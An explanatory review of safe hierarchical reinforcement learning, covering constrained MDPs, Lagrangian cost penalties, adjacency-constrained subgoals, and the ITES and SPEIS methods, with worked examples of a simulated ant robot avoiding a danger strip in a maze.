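# Safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning: safe subgoals, costs without gradients, and learned world models

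## What does safety mean for an agent that sets its own subgoals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work between a policy that picks intermediate targets, or subgoals, and another that picks the movements to reach them. This helps with long tasks, such as walking a legged robot through a maze, where useful reward may be hundreds of steps away. Safe reinforcement learning seeks reward while limiting harm. Few papers combine hierarchical and safe reinforcement learning, and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes the combination as largely unexplored.

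In one of their test tasks, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to reach a goal on the far side of a C-shaped wall. A danger strip runs along the wall, and each step the ant spends inside it adds a cost of 1. The total cost should stay at or below 25 over an episode of at most 500 steps. The ant senses its own coordinates, joint angles and velocities, but not the wall.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

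A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, here the ant's position and body configuration. An action *a* is what the agent does next, here eight numbers that drive the ant's eight joints. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward *r*. A policy π is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

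Agents seldom know this value exactly, so they learn a critic, a network Q(*s*, *a*) that predicts the future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. One step later, adding the reward received to the critic's estimate for the next state gives a new prediction based on slightly more information. Training reduces the difference between the two predictions, called the temporal-difference (TD) error.

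Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost *c*, which records violations separately from reward. In the maze it is 1 inside the strip and 0 elsewhere. A cost critic predicts future cost just as the ordinary critic predicts future reward. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts both signals into one problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

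The agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within the limit *d*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this is one of the most popular ways to state a safety constraint because cost then has the same additive form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

Whether an agent counts as safe depends on how a paper discounts cost and on the limit *d*, which a person chooses. Many papers discount cost as well as reward. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 then counts for only about 0.05 of a violation at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is much looser than the same limit on the raw count. Gorbov and colleagues set *d* at 25 for the C-shaped wall and at 200 for a W-shaped one, both with 500-step episodes, so an ant that spends two fifths of its time in the second maze's danger strip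 counts as safe.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The policy changes to increase *L*, and after each round the multiplier λ changes by the size of the violation times a learning rate α. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. λ rises while cost exceeds the limit and can fall once cost is comfortably below it.

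Suppose the ant has learned two routes. The short one runs along the wall, with a return of 100 and a cost of 60; the wide one has a return of 90 and a cost of 10. Let the cost limit *d* be 25, the step size α be 0.01 and the initial multiplier λ be 0.1. We can leave out the term λ*d* because it is the same for both routes. The short route then scores 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 94 and the wide one 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, so training favours the short route. Its cost is 35 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.1 + 0.01 × 35 = 0.45. The scores are now 73 and 85.5, and training moves to the wide route. Its cost is 15 under the limit, so λ drops to 0.30 and then to 0.15, where the short route again scores higher, with 91 against 88.5.

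The oscillation in the two-route example also occurs in deep reinforcement learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded cost and multiplier rising and falling a quarter of a cycle apart. They attributed this to the basic rule, which only accumulates past violations, and damped the swings by adding terms for the violation's current size and its trend. They also pointed out that convergence proofs for the basic method assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so an agent may pass through many over-limit policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty stays at zero until mean cost has crossed the limit, and can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

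A single λ also gives cost the same weight everywhere in the maze. Some newer methods train a network to output a multiplier for each state, which can in theory control risk locally. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the way such a network generalises between states makes the oscillation worse.

### A policy that sets subgoals and a policy that reaches them

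The two-level design that recurs in this literature appears in HIRO, a method from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Every *k* steps the high-level policy looks at the state and issues a subgoal *g*. In between, the low-level policy looks at the state and the current subgoal and picks an action at every step. The low-level policy ignores the task's own reward and earns an internal one for closing the distance:

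$$r_{\text{in}}(s,g)=-\lVert \phi(s)-g\rVert$$

The function φ maps a full state to the part that a subgoal specifies. In a maze, φ might keep the ant's coordinates and discard its joint angles and speeds. Gorbov and colleagues design φ by hand for each task, which they list as a limitation. HIRO avoids this by setting goals directly in the ant's positional observations, including those of its joints. It expresses each goal as a desired change from the current state.

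The high-level policy learns from the task's reward, summed over the *k* steps that a subgoal lasts. Each training example consists of a starting state, a subgoal, the summed reward and the state *k* steps later. If subgoals end when the agent reaches them instead of after a fixed number of steps, the time between decisions varies. A decision problem with irregular intervals between choices is called a semi-Markov decision process.

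The internal reward depends only on distance, so a low-level policy trained on it alone will walk through the danger strip whenever the direct line crosses it. The high-level policy receives only the summed cost of each leg, so it can't tell where in the leg a violation happened. The two policies also learn at the same time. Nachum and colleagues observed that a subgoal issued early in training may produce quite different movements later, because the low-level policy has changed. They therefore relabel old experience with the goal that best explains the old movements under the current low-level policy. Cost data become outdated in the same way. A subgoal near the wall may have a low cost for an ant that walks steadily but a high cost for the same ant a thousand updates earlier.

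When a wall blocks the straight line to the goal, a single-level policy rewarded for getting closer to the goal tends to stall at the wall. A hierarchical policy can set subgoals that lead around it.

### Options, the other kind of hierarchy

A subgoal is a place for the agent to reach, and one low-level policy, shared across all subgoals, controls how it gets there. An option is a behaviour defined by a set of states where it may start, a policy of its own, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "follow the wall to the next corner" could be an option. The high-level policy chooses among such options.

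Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, made an early attempt to build safety into options. They began with option-critic, an algorithm that learns the options themselves as well as the choice among them, and added a penalty on surprise:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,\omega_0)-\psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]\,\big]$$

Here ω₀ is the option chosen in the starting state *s*₀, δ is the TD error there, and ψ is the weight of the penalty. As the critic improves, the average of δ goes to zero, so the average of δ² measures the variance of the outcome. An agent trained this way gives up some expected return to stay where results are predictable.

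The clearest test was a grid of four rooms with a frozen patch. Ordinary floor gave a reward of 0, and frozen squares gave a random reward between −15 and 15 that averaged 0, so an agent maximizing only expected return gained nothing by avoiding them. With ψ = 0.05 the agent visited the patch less often, and its returns varied less over 200 trials. In three Atari games the best-tuned penalty raised the average score over 100 games, from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q\*bert. The Q\*bert gain is weak evidence, since the standard deviations across games were 6,107 without the penalty and 3,347 with it, and an agent without options had scored 21,308. The results also depended heavily on tuning, and at ψ = 0.25 the Q\*bert score fell to 298.

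A deeper problem is that the penalty measures uncertainty, so it can miss a predictable danger. The journal version of *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) calls a behaviour safe if it avoids regions where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain. The ant's danger strip is predictable, with a fixed cost of 1 per step. Even if the designer subtracted that cost from the reward, a good critic would learn to predict it, δ would shrink, and the penalty would fade while the ant kept walking through the strip.

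*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) targets harm directly, using a critic that estimates the probability that an option will finish without an unsafe step. The critic multiplies the safety probabilities of the steps in each possible run and averages over runs, so an option with ten steps at 0.99 each has about a 0.90 probability of finishing safely. The agent then favours options with high estimates. On the larger of two simulated city maps, an agent using a critic learned during training had 83% fewer cumulative violations than a Lagrangian agent with the same options. However, the experimenters supplied the options, a correct set of safety rules and noise-free sensors, none of which the ant has.

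### Three requirements under one word

The CMDP limits average cost, so very different behaviours can satisfy the same constraint. For example, two ants can both meet the limit *J_C* ≤ 25 with a mean cost of exactly 25. One spends 25 steps in the strip in every episode. The other completes nineteen episodes without a violation, then stands in the strip for all 500 steps of the twentieth.

Such a mixture can be optimal. With the two routes from the worked example, the best policy under the CMDP takes the short route, which has a cost of 60, in 30% of episodes and the wide one in the rest, for a mean return of 93 and a mean cost of 25. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in trained agents balancing a double pendulum. Two standard constrained algorithms met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others.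 The team had designed that environment so that task and safety conflicted, but they also saw frequent over-limit episodes in a reaching task and in Safety Gym, a widely used set of navigation tasks with hazards.

A stricter requirement bounds bad outcomes. One version, the chance constraint, caps the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr\big(s_t\ \text{is unsafe for some } t\big)\le\varepsilon$$

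With ε = 0.05, the ant that misbehaves in one episode out of twenty satisfies the constraint, and the ant that dips into the strip every time violates it, although their mean costs are equal. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that expected-cost and probability constraints are not equivalent. However, the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a designer could guarantee the 5% bound by setting *d* = 0.05, which is 500 times tighter than the limit in the maze.

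Another version limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) borrows this measure from finance. Sootla and colleagues go further and require every episode's total cost to stay within the limit with probability one.

The strictest requirement allows no violation at any step. For the ant, this means Pr(*c_t* = 0) = 1 for every *t*, so even the wide route fails because it includes ten steps in the strip. Wachi and colleagues connect this form to control barrier functions and Lyapunov functions, tools from control theory that keep a system inside a safe set. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also applies the requirement during training, with planetary exploration and healthcare as motivating cases. An agent that discovers the strip only by stepping into it cannot comply,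 so it needs prior knowledge. Sootla and colleagues note that methods rooted in classical control tend to assume a partial model of the system and an initial policy that is already safe.

Papers on hierarchical agents mostly test the expected-cost version of safety after training. Gorbov and colleagues average total cost over 40 evaluation episodes. In the C-shaped maze, their method, ITES, had a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 over five random seeds. Its mean is safe under a limit of 25, but the upper end of the range is 32.5. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026), built for single-level agents, also averages total cost after training, using 128 episodes and a limit of 25. Mestres and colleagues observe that common constrained methods generally don't guarantee that the constraint holds while the agent is still learning.

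### Four ways to fail at the wall

The most obvious failure is a subgoal inside the danger strip. The high-level policy earns reward for progress, and the quickest way around the C passes close to its tip, so subgoals drift there. A skilled low-level policy makes this worse because it reaches the subgoal promptly and waits there, incurring a cost of 1 per step until the next subgoal arrives.

The route between safe subgoals can still be unsafe. If one subgoal lies on each side of the tip, both well clear of the strip, the straight line between them still crosses the strip. Speed can also make a route unsafe, even when there is no corner to go around. Gorbov and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on its way to a safe subgoal. If φ keeps only coordinates, the subgoal specifies where the robot should end up but not how fast it should be moving when it arrives,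 so the robot may overshoot into the strip.

A subgoal can also be safe but out of reach. For example, a subgoal just across the wall may be close in a straight line but require a long detour. A classifier that checks only whether the location is hazardous will approve it. The low-level policy, rewarded for reducing its distance to the subgoal, then moves up against the near side of the wall, inside the hazardous strip, and stays there. Gorbov and colleagues observed a version of this when they relied on such a classifier alone. The high-level policy learned to place subgoals in safe regions behind obstacles, which left the low-level policy with a long detour it could not manage. Whether the ant can reach a subgoal is therefore a safety question, even though the cost signal at the subgoal is zero.

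The remaining failure appears only when costs are added up over the whole episode. If the ant receives a new subgoal every 10 steps, a 500-step episode has 50 legs. Suppose the ant enters the strip for one step in each leg. No leg looks alarming, with nine safe steps out of ten, but the episode's total cost is 50, twice the limit. Dividing the limit equally among the legs does not help much, because each leg is then allowed a cost of only 0.5, which a single step in the strip exceeds. Yet rounding the tip of the wall may well take several costly steps in a row, which would fit within the episode's limit if the ant had been careful elsewhere. To make that trade, the agent needs to know how much of the limit remains. An ordinary policy lacks this information because it chooses actions from the current state, which does not record past cost. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining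 amount to the state, so that the policy can choose different actions at the same position by the wall, depending on how much of the limit is left.

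## How can an agent choose subgoals that are safe?

A subgoal outside the danger strip can still be out of reach or lead the ant through the strip on the way, as with the C-shaped wall. The agent therefore has to consider the subgoal's location, whether the ant can get there in the time a subgoal lasts, and how much cost to expect on the way. The expected cost depends on the route the low-level policy will take, which changes as that policy learns.

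### How ITES combines the checks

ITES learns a separate estimate for each check and adds them to an estimate of reward. Gorbov and colleagues train the high-level policy to output subgoals that make this loss small:

$$L^h=-Q^h(s,s_g,g)+\beta_{\text{adj}}\,L_{\text{adj}}(s,s_g)-\beta_{\text{safe}}\,C_M(s_g,s)+\lambda\,Q_c^h(s,s_g,g)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s_g* the proposed subgoal and *g* the final goal. The reward critic *Q^h* predicts the task reward that will follow if the agent issues this subgoal. It has a minus sign so that a higher predicted reward lowers the loss.

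The adjacency penalty *L*_adj grows when the subgoal is too many steps away. The cost model *C_M* gives the probability that the subgoal is a safe place, and the cost critic *Q_c^h* predicts the cost that will follow from choosing it. Gorbov and colleagues set the two β weights by hand (20 for adjacency and 800 for safety in the ant maze), while the multiplier λ changes automatically during training.

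### What it means for a subgoal to be within reach

The adjacency penalty comes from HRAC, a hierarchical method with no safety component. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured distance in steps of travel instead of metres. Their shortest transition distance is the expected number of steps from one state to another under the fastest possible policy:

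$$d_{\text{st}}(s_1,s_2)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[T_{s_1s_2}\,\big|\,\pi\big]$$

*T* is the number of steps until the agent first arrives. A subgoal is *k*-step adjacent to the current state if this distance is at most *k*, the number of steps before the agent gets its next subgoal. ITES uses *k* = 20 in the ant maze. A point behind the wall might be one metre from the ant but sixty steps away, so it isn't adjacent.

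Computing this distance exactly is often as hard as learning a perfect low-level policy, so Zhang and colleagues estimate only whether two places are within *k* steps of each other. During training, they record which pairs of places the ant visited within *k* steps of each other. For the ant tasks, they divide the floor into 1×1 cells to keep the record finite. Because the low-level policy keeps changing, the record combines paths from many policies and gradually includes faster routes.

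A table of visited pairs gives no answer for new places and has no slope for the high-level policy to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a network ψ, which turns each position into a point in an abstract space, with a contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,l\,\max\big(D_{ij}-\epsilon,\,0\big)+(1-l)\,\max\big(\epsilon+\delta-D_{ij},\,0\big)\Big],\qquad D_{ij}=\lVert\psi(g_i)-\psi(g_j)\rVert$$

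The label *l* is 1 if the table marks positions *g_i* and *g_j* as adjacent and 0 otherwise. ITES sets ε to 1 and δ to 0.2, so training pulls adjacent pairs to within a distance of 1 and pushes all other pairs at least 1.2 apart. After enough training, two points on opposite sides of the wall should end up far apart in this space, even if they are close together on the floor.

The high-level policy then pays a penalty for any subgoal outside the radius ε:

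$$L_{\text{adj}}(s,s_g)=\max\big(\lVert\psi(\phi(s))-\psi(s_g)\rVert-\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

Gorbov and colleagues use the symbol *L*_adj for both formulas, but the contrastive loss trains only the network ψ, while the penalty trains the policy. When a subgoal is too far away, the policy can use the slope of the penalty to move it closer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked better than giving the policy a negative reward for non-adjacent subgoals, and about as well as using a perfect adjacency table taken from the simulator.

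Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can restrict its subgoals to nearby states without ruling out good plans. The agent can replace any distant subgoal with the *k*-th state along the shortest path to it. The first *k* steps towards either subgoal are the same, so the agent loses nothing. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the low-level policy is already optimal. An extended version, *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), covers environments with random outcomes and shows that the loss of value there is bounded.

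These guarantees concern reward. HRAC measures adjacency by the fastest route, including routes through the danger strip, so a point 18 steps away that way counts as adjacent even if the safe route takes 30. An ant that avoids the strip will then fail to reach the subgoal before it receives the next one. None of HRAC's experiments had a separate cost signal, although in one task the ant had to collect apples and avoid bombs.

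Adjacency can also give an agent too little guidance to reach distant goals. In an ant maze with sparse rewards, *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a success rate of 65.1% for its own method, HIGL, against 17.6% for HRAC. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2026) used failed and partly successful attempts to learn the boundary of reachable subgoals. A safe agent could use the same kind of data, but each failed attempt near a hazard may add to its safety cost.

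### Safe places behind the wall

The cost model is a classifier trained on states that the agent has visited and labelled as safe or unsafe. It outputs the probability that a state is safe, and Gorbov and colleagues say that maximising this probability helps move subgoals away from the boundary of the unsafe region. A point one step outside the region might score 0.6 and a point well clear of it 0.99, although the true cost is zero at both.

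The classifier relies only on what the agent observes from its current state, so its predictions should be most accurate for nearby subgoals. In ITES, the adjacency penalty keeps subgoals close enough for the classifier to work. The ant can't sense walls, so in the maze the classifier has to learn the position of the strip from coordinates, in effect learning a map of that particular maze.

When Gorbov and colleagues used this loss without the cost critic, the high-level policy could learn to place subgoals behind obstacles, the failure described earlier. This is surprising, because the adjacency penalty should discourage such subgoals. They don't explain why it didn't, but there are two plausible reasons. The adjacency network learns only from places the ant has visited, so before the ant has explored the far side of the wall, the network may treat a point there as close. The loss weights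 may also matter. With the published values, raising the safety score by 0.05 lowers the loss by 40, enough to cancel the adjacency penalty for a subgoal at three times the permitted radius.

The cost critic *Q_c^h* predicts the discounted cost over the rest of the episode if the agent issues a given subgoal. It learns from the actual cost the ant incurs during each *k*-step leg. If the ant responds to a subgoal behind the wall by standing in the danger strip for 20 steps, that leg has a cost of 20, and the critic learns to predict a high cost for similar subgoals. The critic therefore accounts for problems that checking a subgoal's location would miss, including a route that cuts the corner and a low-level policy that gets stuck.

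The multiplier λ weights this prediction and follows the Lagrangian rule given earlier, with the critic's prediction in place of the policy's expected total cost. The prediction excludes any cost the ant has already incurred, which matters when many subgoals share one limit.

The table below compares two subgoals. The agent prefers the one with the lower loss. The weights of 20 and 800 come from ITES, and all other numbers are invented.

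| | Point behind the wall | Point on the way round the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, *Q^h* | −30 | −32 |
| Adjacency penalty, *L*_adj | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safety score, *C_M* | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Predicted cost, *Q_c^h* | 60 | 20 |
| Loss without the cost critic | 30 + 10 − 792 = −752 | 32 + 0 − 760 = −728 |
| Loss with the cost critic, λ = 1 | −752 + 60 = −692 | −728 + 20 = −708 |

Without the cost critic, the agent picks the point behind the wall because it is slightly farther from the danger strip, and the adjacency penalty counts against it by only 10. With λ = 1, the 40-point difference in predicted cost reverses the order, and any λ above 0.6 would do the same. The point behind the wall is predicted to exceed the cost limit of 25 by 35, so λ would quickly rise past 0.6.

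The evidence for this remedy is thin. Gorbov and colleagues describe the subgoals behind obstacles in a few sentences and don't say how often they occurred. They compared ITES with and without the cost critic only in PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot crosses an open floor with circular hazard zones. That task has no walls, so the comparison can't show whether the critic prevents the subgoals behind obstacles that led them to add it. The critic also learns from experience, so the ant must make some unsafe journeys before the critic can predict which journeys are unsafe.

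### SPEIS and inherited safety

*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPEIS, an earlier method from an overlapping team that does not explicitly check whether a subgoal is safe. SPEIS uses subgoals only during training, after which a single policy steers the agent directly toward the final goal.

That policy, which Angulo and colleagues call the safe policy, has a reward critic, a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. A second policy proposes subgoals to help it learn. A good subgoal in SPEIS is a halfway point, which minimises the longer of the two legs:

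$$\max\big(\,|V(s,s_g)|,\;|V(s_g,g)|\,\big)$$

The agent receives a reward of −1 per step, so |*V*| is roughly the number of steps a leg takes. If the goal is 40 steps away, a subgoal after 10 steps makes the longer leg 30 steps, while a subgoal after 20 steps makes both legs 20 steps and scores better. The subgoal policy must also propose subgoals close to the distribution of states in the agent's stored experience, to avoid impossible ones. A SPEIS subgoal describes a full state, including the robot's sensor readings of nearby obstacles, instead of coordinates alone.

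The safe policy then learns to act towards the distant goal much as it would act towards the nearer subgoal. In effect it maximises

$$Q_r(s,a,g)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a,g)-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s,g)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,s,s_g)\big)$$

where *Q_r* and *Q_c* are the reward and cost critics. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is small when the policy would choose similar actions for the goal and the subgoal.

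The subgoal score doesn't include the safety cost, which is 1 whenever the robot comes within 0.3 metres of an obstacle. Safety affects the choice of subgoals indirectly, in two ways. First, the subgoal policy learns from experience collected by the safe policy, so as the safe policy becomes more careful, more of the stored states lie away from obstacles. Second, a collision brings a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, which makes |*V*| larger for legs that often end in a crash. A 10% chance of collision on a leg adds about 10 steps to its estimated length. But a subgoal 0.2 metres from an obstacle gets no such penalty if the robot can reach it without touching anything, even though the safety cost there is 1.

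Angulo and colleagues say the subgoals themselves become safer. Their evidence is a picture of predicted subgoals with and without the safety component, in which one SPEIS subgoal has a smaller standard deviation. A smaller standard deviation means the prediction is more certain, but the predicted subgoal could still be unsafe. They don't count the proposed subgoals that fell within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, which would have tested the claim directly.

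A poor subgoal does less damage in SPEIS than in ITES, where the low-level policy tries to reach the subgoal wherever it is. In SPEIS the robot never has to reach the subgoal, and the cost critic can outweigh the subgoal's influence on the safe policy.

### How well SPEIS performed

Angulo and colleagues tested four simulated robots in Safety Gym: a simple point robot, a car, a four-legged robot called Doggo, and a sweeper that controls its coordinates directly. Each moved in a 4 × 4 metre area with eight circular hazards, whose positions changed every episode. They also tested a simulated vehicle in narrow corridors. Level 1 tasks needed at most one turn and level 2 tasks needed two.

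The comparison methods included soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard single-level algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier. They also included CPO, another constrained single-level method; SAC-NCMP, which estimates the risk of an action by trying noisy variations of it; and Lyapunov-RRT, which combines a learned policy with a path planner that has a complete map. Another comparison was SPEIS without its safety component. The table gives success and collision rates in per cent.

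| Task | SPEIS | SPEIS without safety | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC | CPO (robots) or SAC-NCMP (vehicle) | Lyapunov-RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 92.5 / 2.5 | 88.6 / 11.1 | 53.6 / 3.5 | 61.3 / 12.3 | 60 / 27.5 | 100 / 0 |
| Car | 74.8 / 5.1 | 75.8 / 23.9 | 56.2 / 4.1 | 30.1 / 77.6 | 62 / 32.5 | 95 / 5 |
| Doggo | 79.2 / 5.8 | 74.1 / 20 | 2 / 10 | 8 / 15 | 65 / 30 | 92.5 / 7.5 |
| Sweeper | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 55 / 5 | 15 / 85 | 100 / 0 |
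| Vehicle, level 1 | 92 / 1 | – | 81 / 4.1 | 80.2 / 4.1 | 87 / 2 | 60 / 24 |
| Vehicle, level 2 | 84 / 2 | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 21 | 16 / 78 |

Safety training appears to reduce collisions, while subgoals mainly help a cautious agent reach its goal. Without the safety component, the point robot, car and Doggo collided three to five times as often, but their success rates barely changed. With SAC-Lagrangian, which doesn't use subgoals, collision rates for the point robot and car stayed low but success fell sharply. Angulo and colleagues say that the SAC-Lagrangian agent often stayed where it was.

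The abstract claims success rates "higher by 80% compared to the best-performing methods", but the table doesn't support this. Lyapunov-RRT had a higher success rate than SPEIS on three of the four Safety Gym robots and tied on the fourth. A classical planner with a complete map also solved every corridor task. SPEIS beat the best learned method without subgoals by 5 percentage points on level 1 and by up to 51 points, on level 2. Only the sweeper result comes close to the claim, since SPEIS's 100% success rate is 82% higher than SAC's 55%. The introduction says instead that success was above 80% on average and comparable to the best methods. That fits the table, where SPEIS averages 87% success and 2.7% collisions, so the abstract's wording is probably a mistake.

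There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Angulo and colleagues count a run as successful only if it has no collision, so the success and collision rates shouldn't total more than 100%, but SAC's total 107.7% for the car. They also trained CPO on a different reward from the other methods. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so small differences mean little.

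It is also unclear whether SPEIS met its cost limit. On successful runs, the safety component cut the average time near obstacles from 33.2 steps to 20.7 for the point robot and from 40.2 to 12.5 for Doggo. These figures can't be compared directly with the limit of 3, because they count every step equally and the limit applied to discounted cost.

### Subgoals chosen from unreliable estimates

ITES and SPEIS both choose subgoals by comparing learned predictions, which can be wrong. *RD-HRL* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The paper argues that value functions become noisy when they generalise beyond the recorded trajectories, and that this noise leads the high-level policy to choose poor subgoals.

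*RD-HRL* limits which places the agent compares. It first picks a target from "transition regions" and then chooses a subgoal on the way there. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *RD-HRL*, describes these regions as clusters of states where several recorded trajectories come close enough to connect, so the data show that the agent can switch from one route to another. According to the summary, *RD-HRL* scored 81.1 on one very large ant maze, compared with 52.9 for HIQL, the method it builds on.

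A noisy cost critic would cause a similar problem. Suppose five subgoals all have a true cost of 30, and the critic predicts 18, 25, 30, 34 and 43. The average prediction is correct, but an agent minimizing cost will choose the subgoal predicted at 18. If the cost limit is 25, the agent will expect to stay well within it but will exceed it. The more subgoals the agent compares, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the critic has badly underestimated. Restricting the choice to well-recorded places might help here too, but Shan and colleagues studied reward, not cost. A region where many trajectories meet could also be a dangerous junction that every recorded agent passed through.

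*Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, 2021) addresses uncertainty about where a skill works. The agent builds a chain of skills, called options, backwards from the goal. In a maze task with an ant, the last option takes the ant from some starting region to the goal. That region becomes the target for the previous option, and so on back to the start of the maze.

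Earlier versions of this approach learned each starting region with a single classifier, and the regions tended to shrink. A successful attempt from inside a region changed little because the classifier already included that starting point, but a failed attempt removed part of the region. This made the previous option's target smaller and shifted it, so that option's policy no longer fit, and the failure could spread back along the chain.

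Bagaria and colleagues used two classifiers instead. The pessimistic one covers only places from which the option is very likely to succeed, and these are the previous option's target. The optimistic one covers a wider area from which the agent may still try the option, so that the region can grow. They also gave each option a specific point within its target region as a goal, and chose actions with a learned model of the ant's movement.

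Each change made the chains more reliable in a U-shaped maze. Reliability matters because the chances of success multiply, so five options that each succeed 90% of the time have only a 59% chance of all succeeding in a row. Bagaria and colleagues' method outperformed the earlier version in all three mazes where they compared success rates. The earlier version had some success in the U-shaped maze but none in the other two.

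A reliable subgoal can still be poorly placed. In an open area, choosing points from which the next option had worked before often put the subgoal on the far side of the ant's goal, so the ant overshot. Next to a danger strip, overshooting could add safety cost even though the option counted as a success. A second method, which chose points based on the whole route, avoided the overshoot.

The pessimistic classifier suits safety well because an agent could use it to issue only subgoals that it has strong evidence it can reach without a violation. The training labels would have to change, because Bagaria and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the ant arrives, whatever it walks through on the way. The optimistic classifier is harder to adapt. In their mazes a failed attempt wasted only time, so it made sense to try an option from places where it might fail. Beside the danger strip,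 those places are where the ant is most likely to incur cost, but an agent that never tries them can't learn which ones are safe. Their experiments had no cost signal, so they don't show how much of this exploration an agent could do while staying safe.

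## How can one cost limit be shared across many subgoals?

A cost critic can give the high-level policy an estimate of a subgoal's cost, but whether that cost would break the limit depends on how much the agent has already incurred in the episode. With a limit of 25, a leg with a cost of 5 is acceptable if the ant has incurred little cost so far, but it breaks the limit if the ant has already incurred 22. With a new subgoal every 20 steps, a 500-step episode has 25 legs, and the agent has to keep their total cost within the limit without knowing any leg's cost in advance.

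### Giving every leg its own limit

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) considered and rejected an obvious design, in which the high-level policy issues a cost allowance with each subgoal, such as a cost of at most 4 on the way to a given point. An allowance can be any number, so the high-level policy would have to choose among infinitely many pairs of subgoal and allowance instead of a handful of subgoals. The low-level policy might also meet its allowance by stopping short of the subgoal. If the danger strip is in the way, an ant that stops at its edge loses some reward for distance but incurs no cost.

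Dividing the total is difficult too. An equal split is too strict for a leg that rounds the tip of the wall. If that leg costs 8, allowing 8 for every leg lets the ant through but also permits a total cost of 200. The right split gives that leg at least 8, but the agent can't tell which leg it is until it knows the maze.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) point out in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the low-level policy would also have to earn as much reward as possible under any allowance it might receive. For example, it would have to take the shortcut when the allowance is 8 and the long way round when it is 0. Constrained methods normally train a policy for one limit, and Lu and colleagues think such methods cannot meet this requirement.

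Varakantham worked on both HiLiTE and CoSHRL, which enforce the cost limit only at the high level. In HiLiTE, the agent learns how much cost it has usually incurred by the time it reaches a place. In CoSHRL, the agent plans the whole route in advance and adds up the predicted costs of the legs.

### Learning the cost so far

HiLiTE extends an idea for single-level agents from Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*. An ordinary cost critic predicts the cost still to come from a state. A backward value function estimates the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it gets there. Together they give an estimate for the whole episode, which the agent can compare with the limit at every step:

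$$\overleftarrow{V}_C(s_t)+V_C(s_t)-c(s_t)\;\le\; d$$

The arrow marks the backward value. Both values include the cost of the current step, *c*(*s_t*), so the formula subtracts it once.

The agent learns the backward value much as it learns an ordinary critic, except that the training target adds the current cost to the estimate for the previous state instead of the next one. Several earlier states may lead to the same state, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. The agent doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, because Satija and colleagues prove that ordinary experience contains the earlier states in the right proportions.

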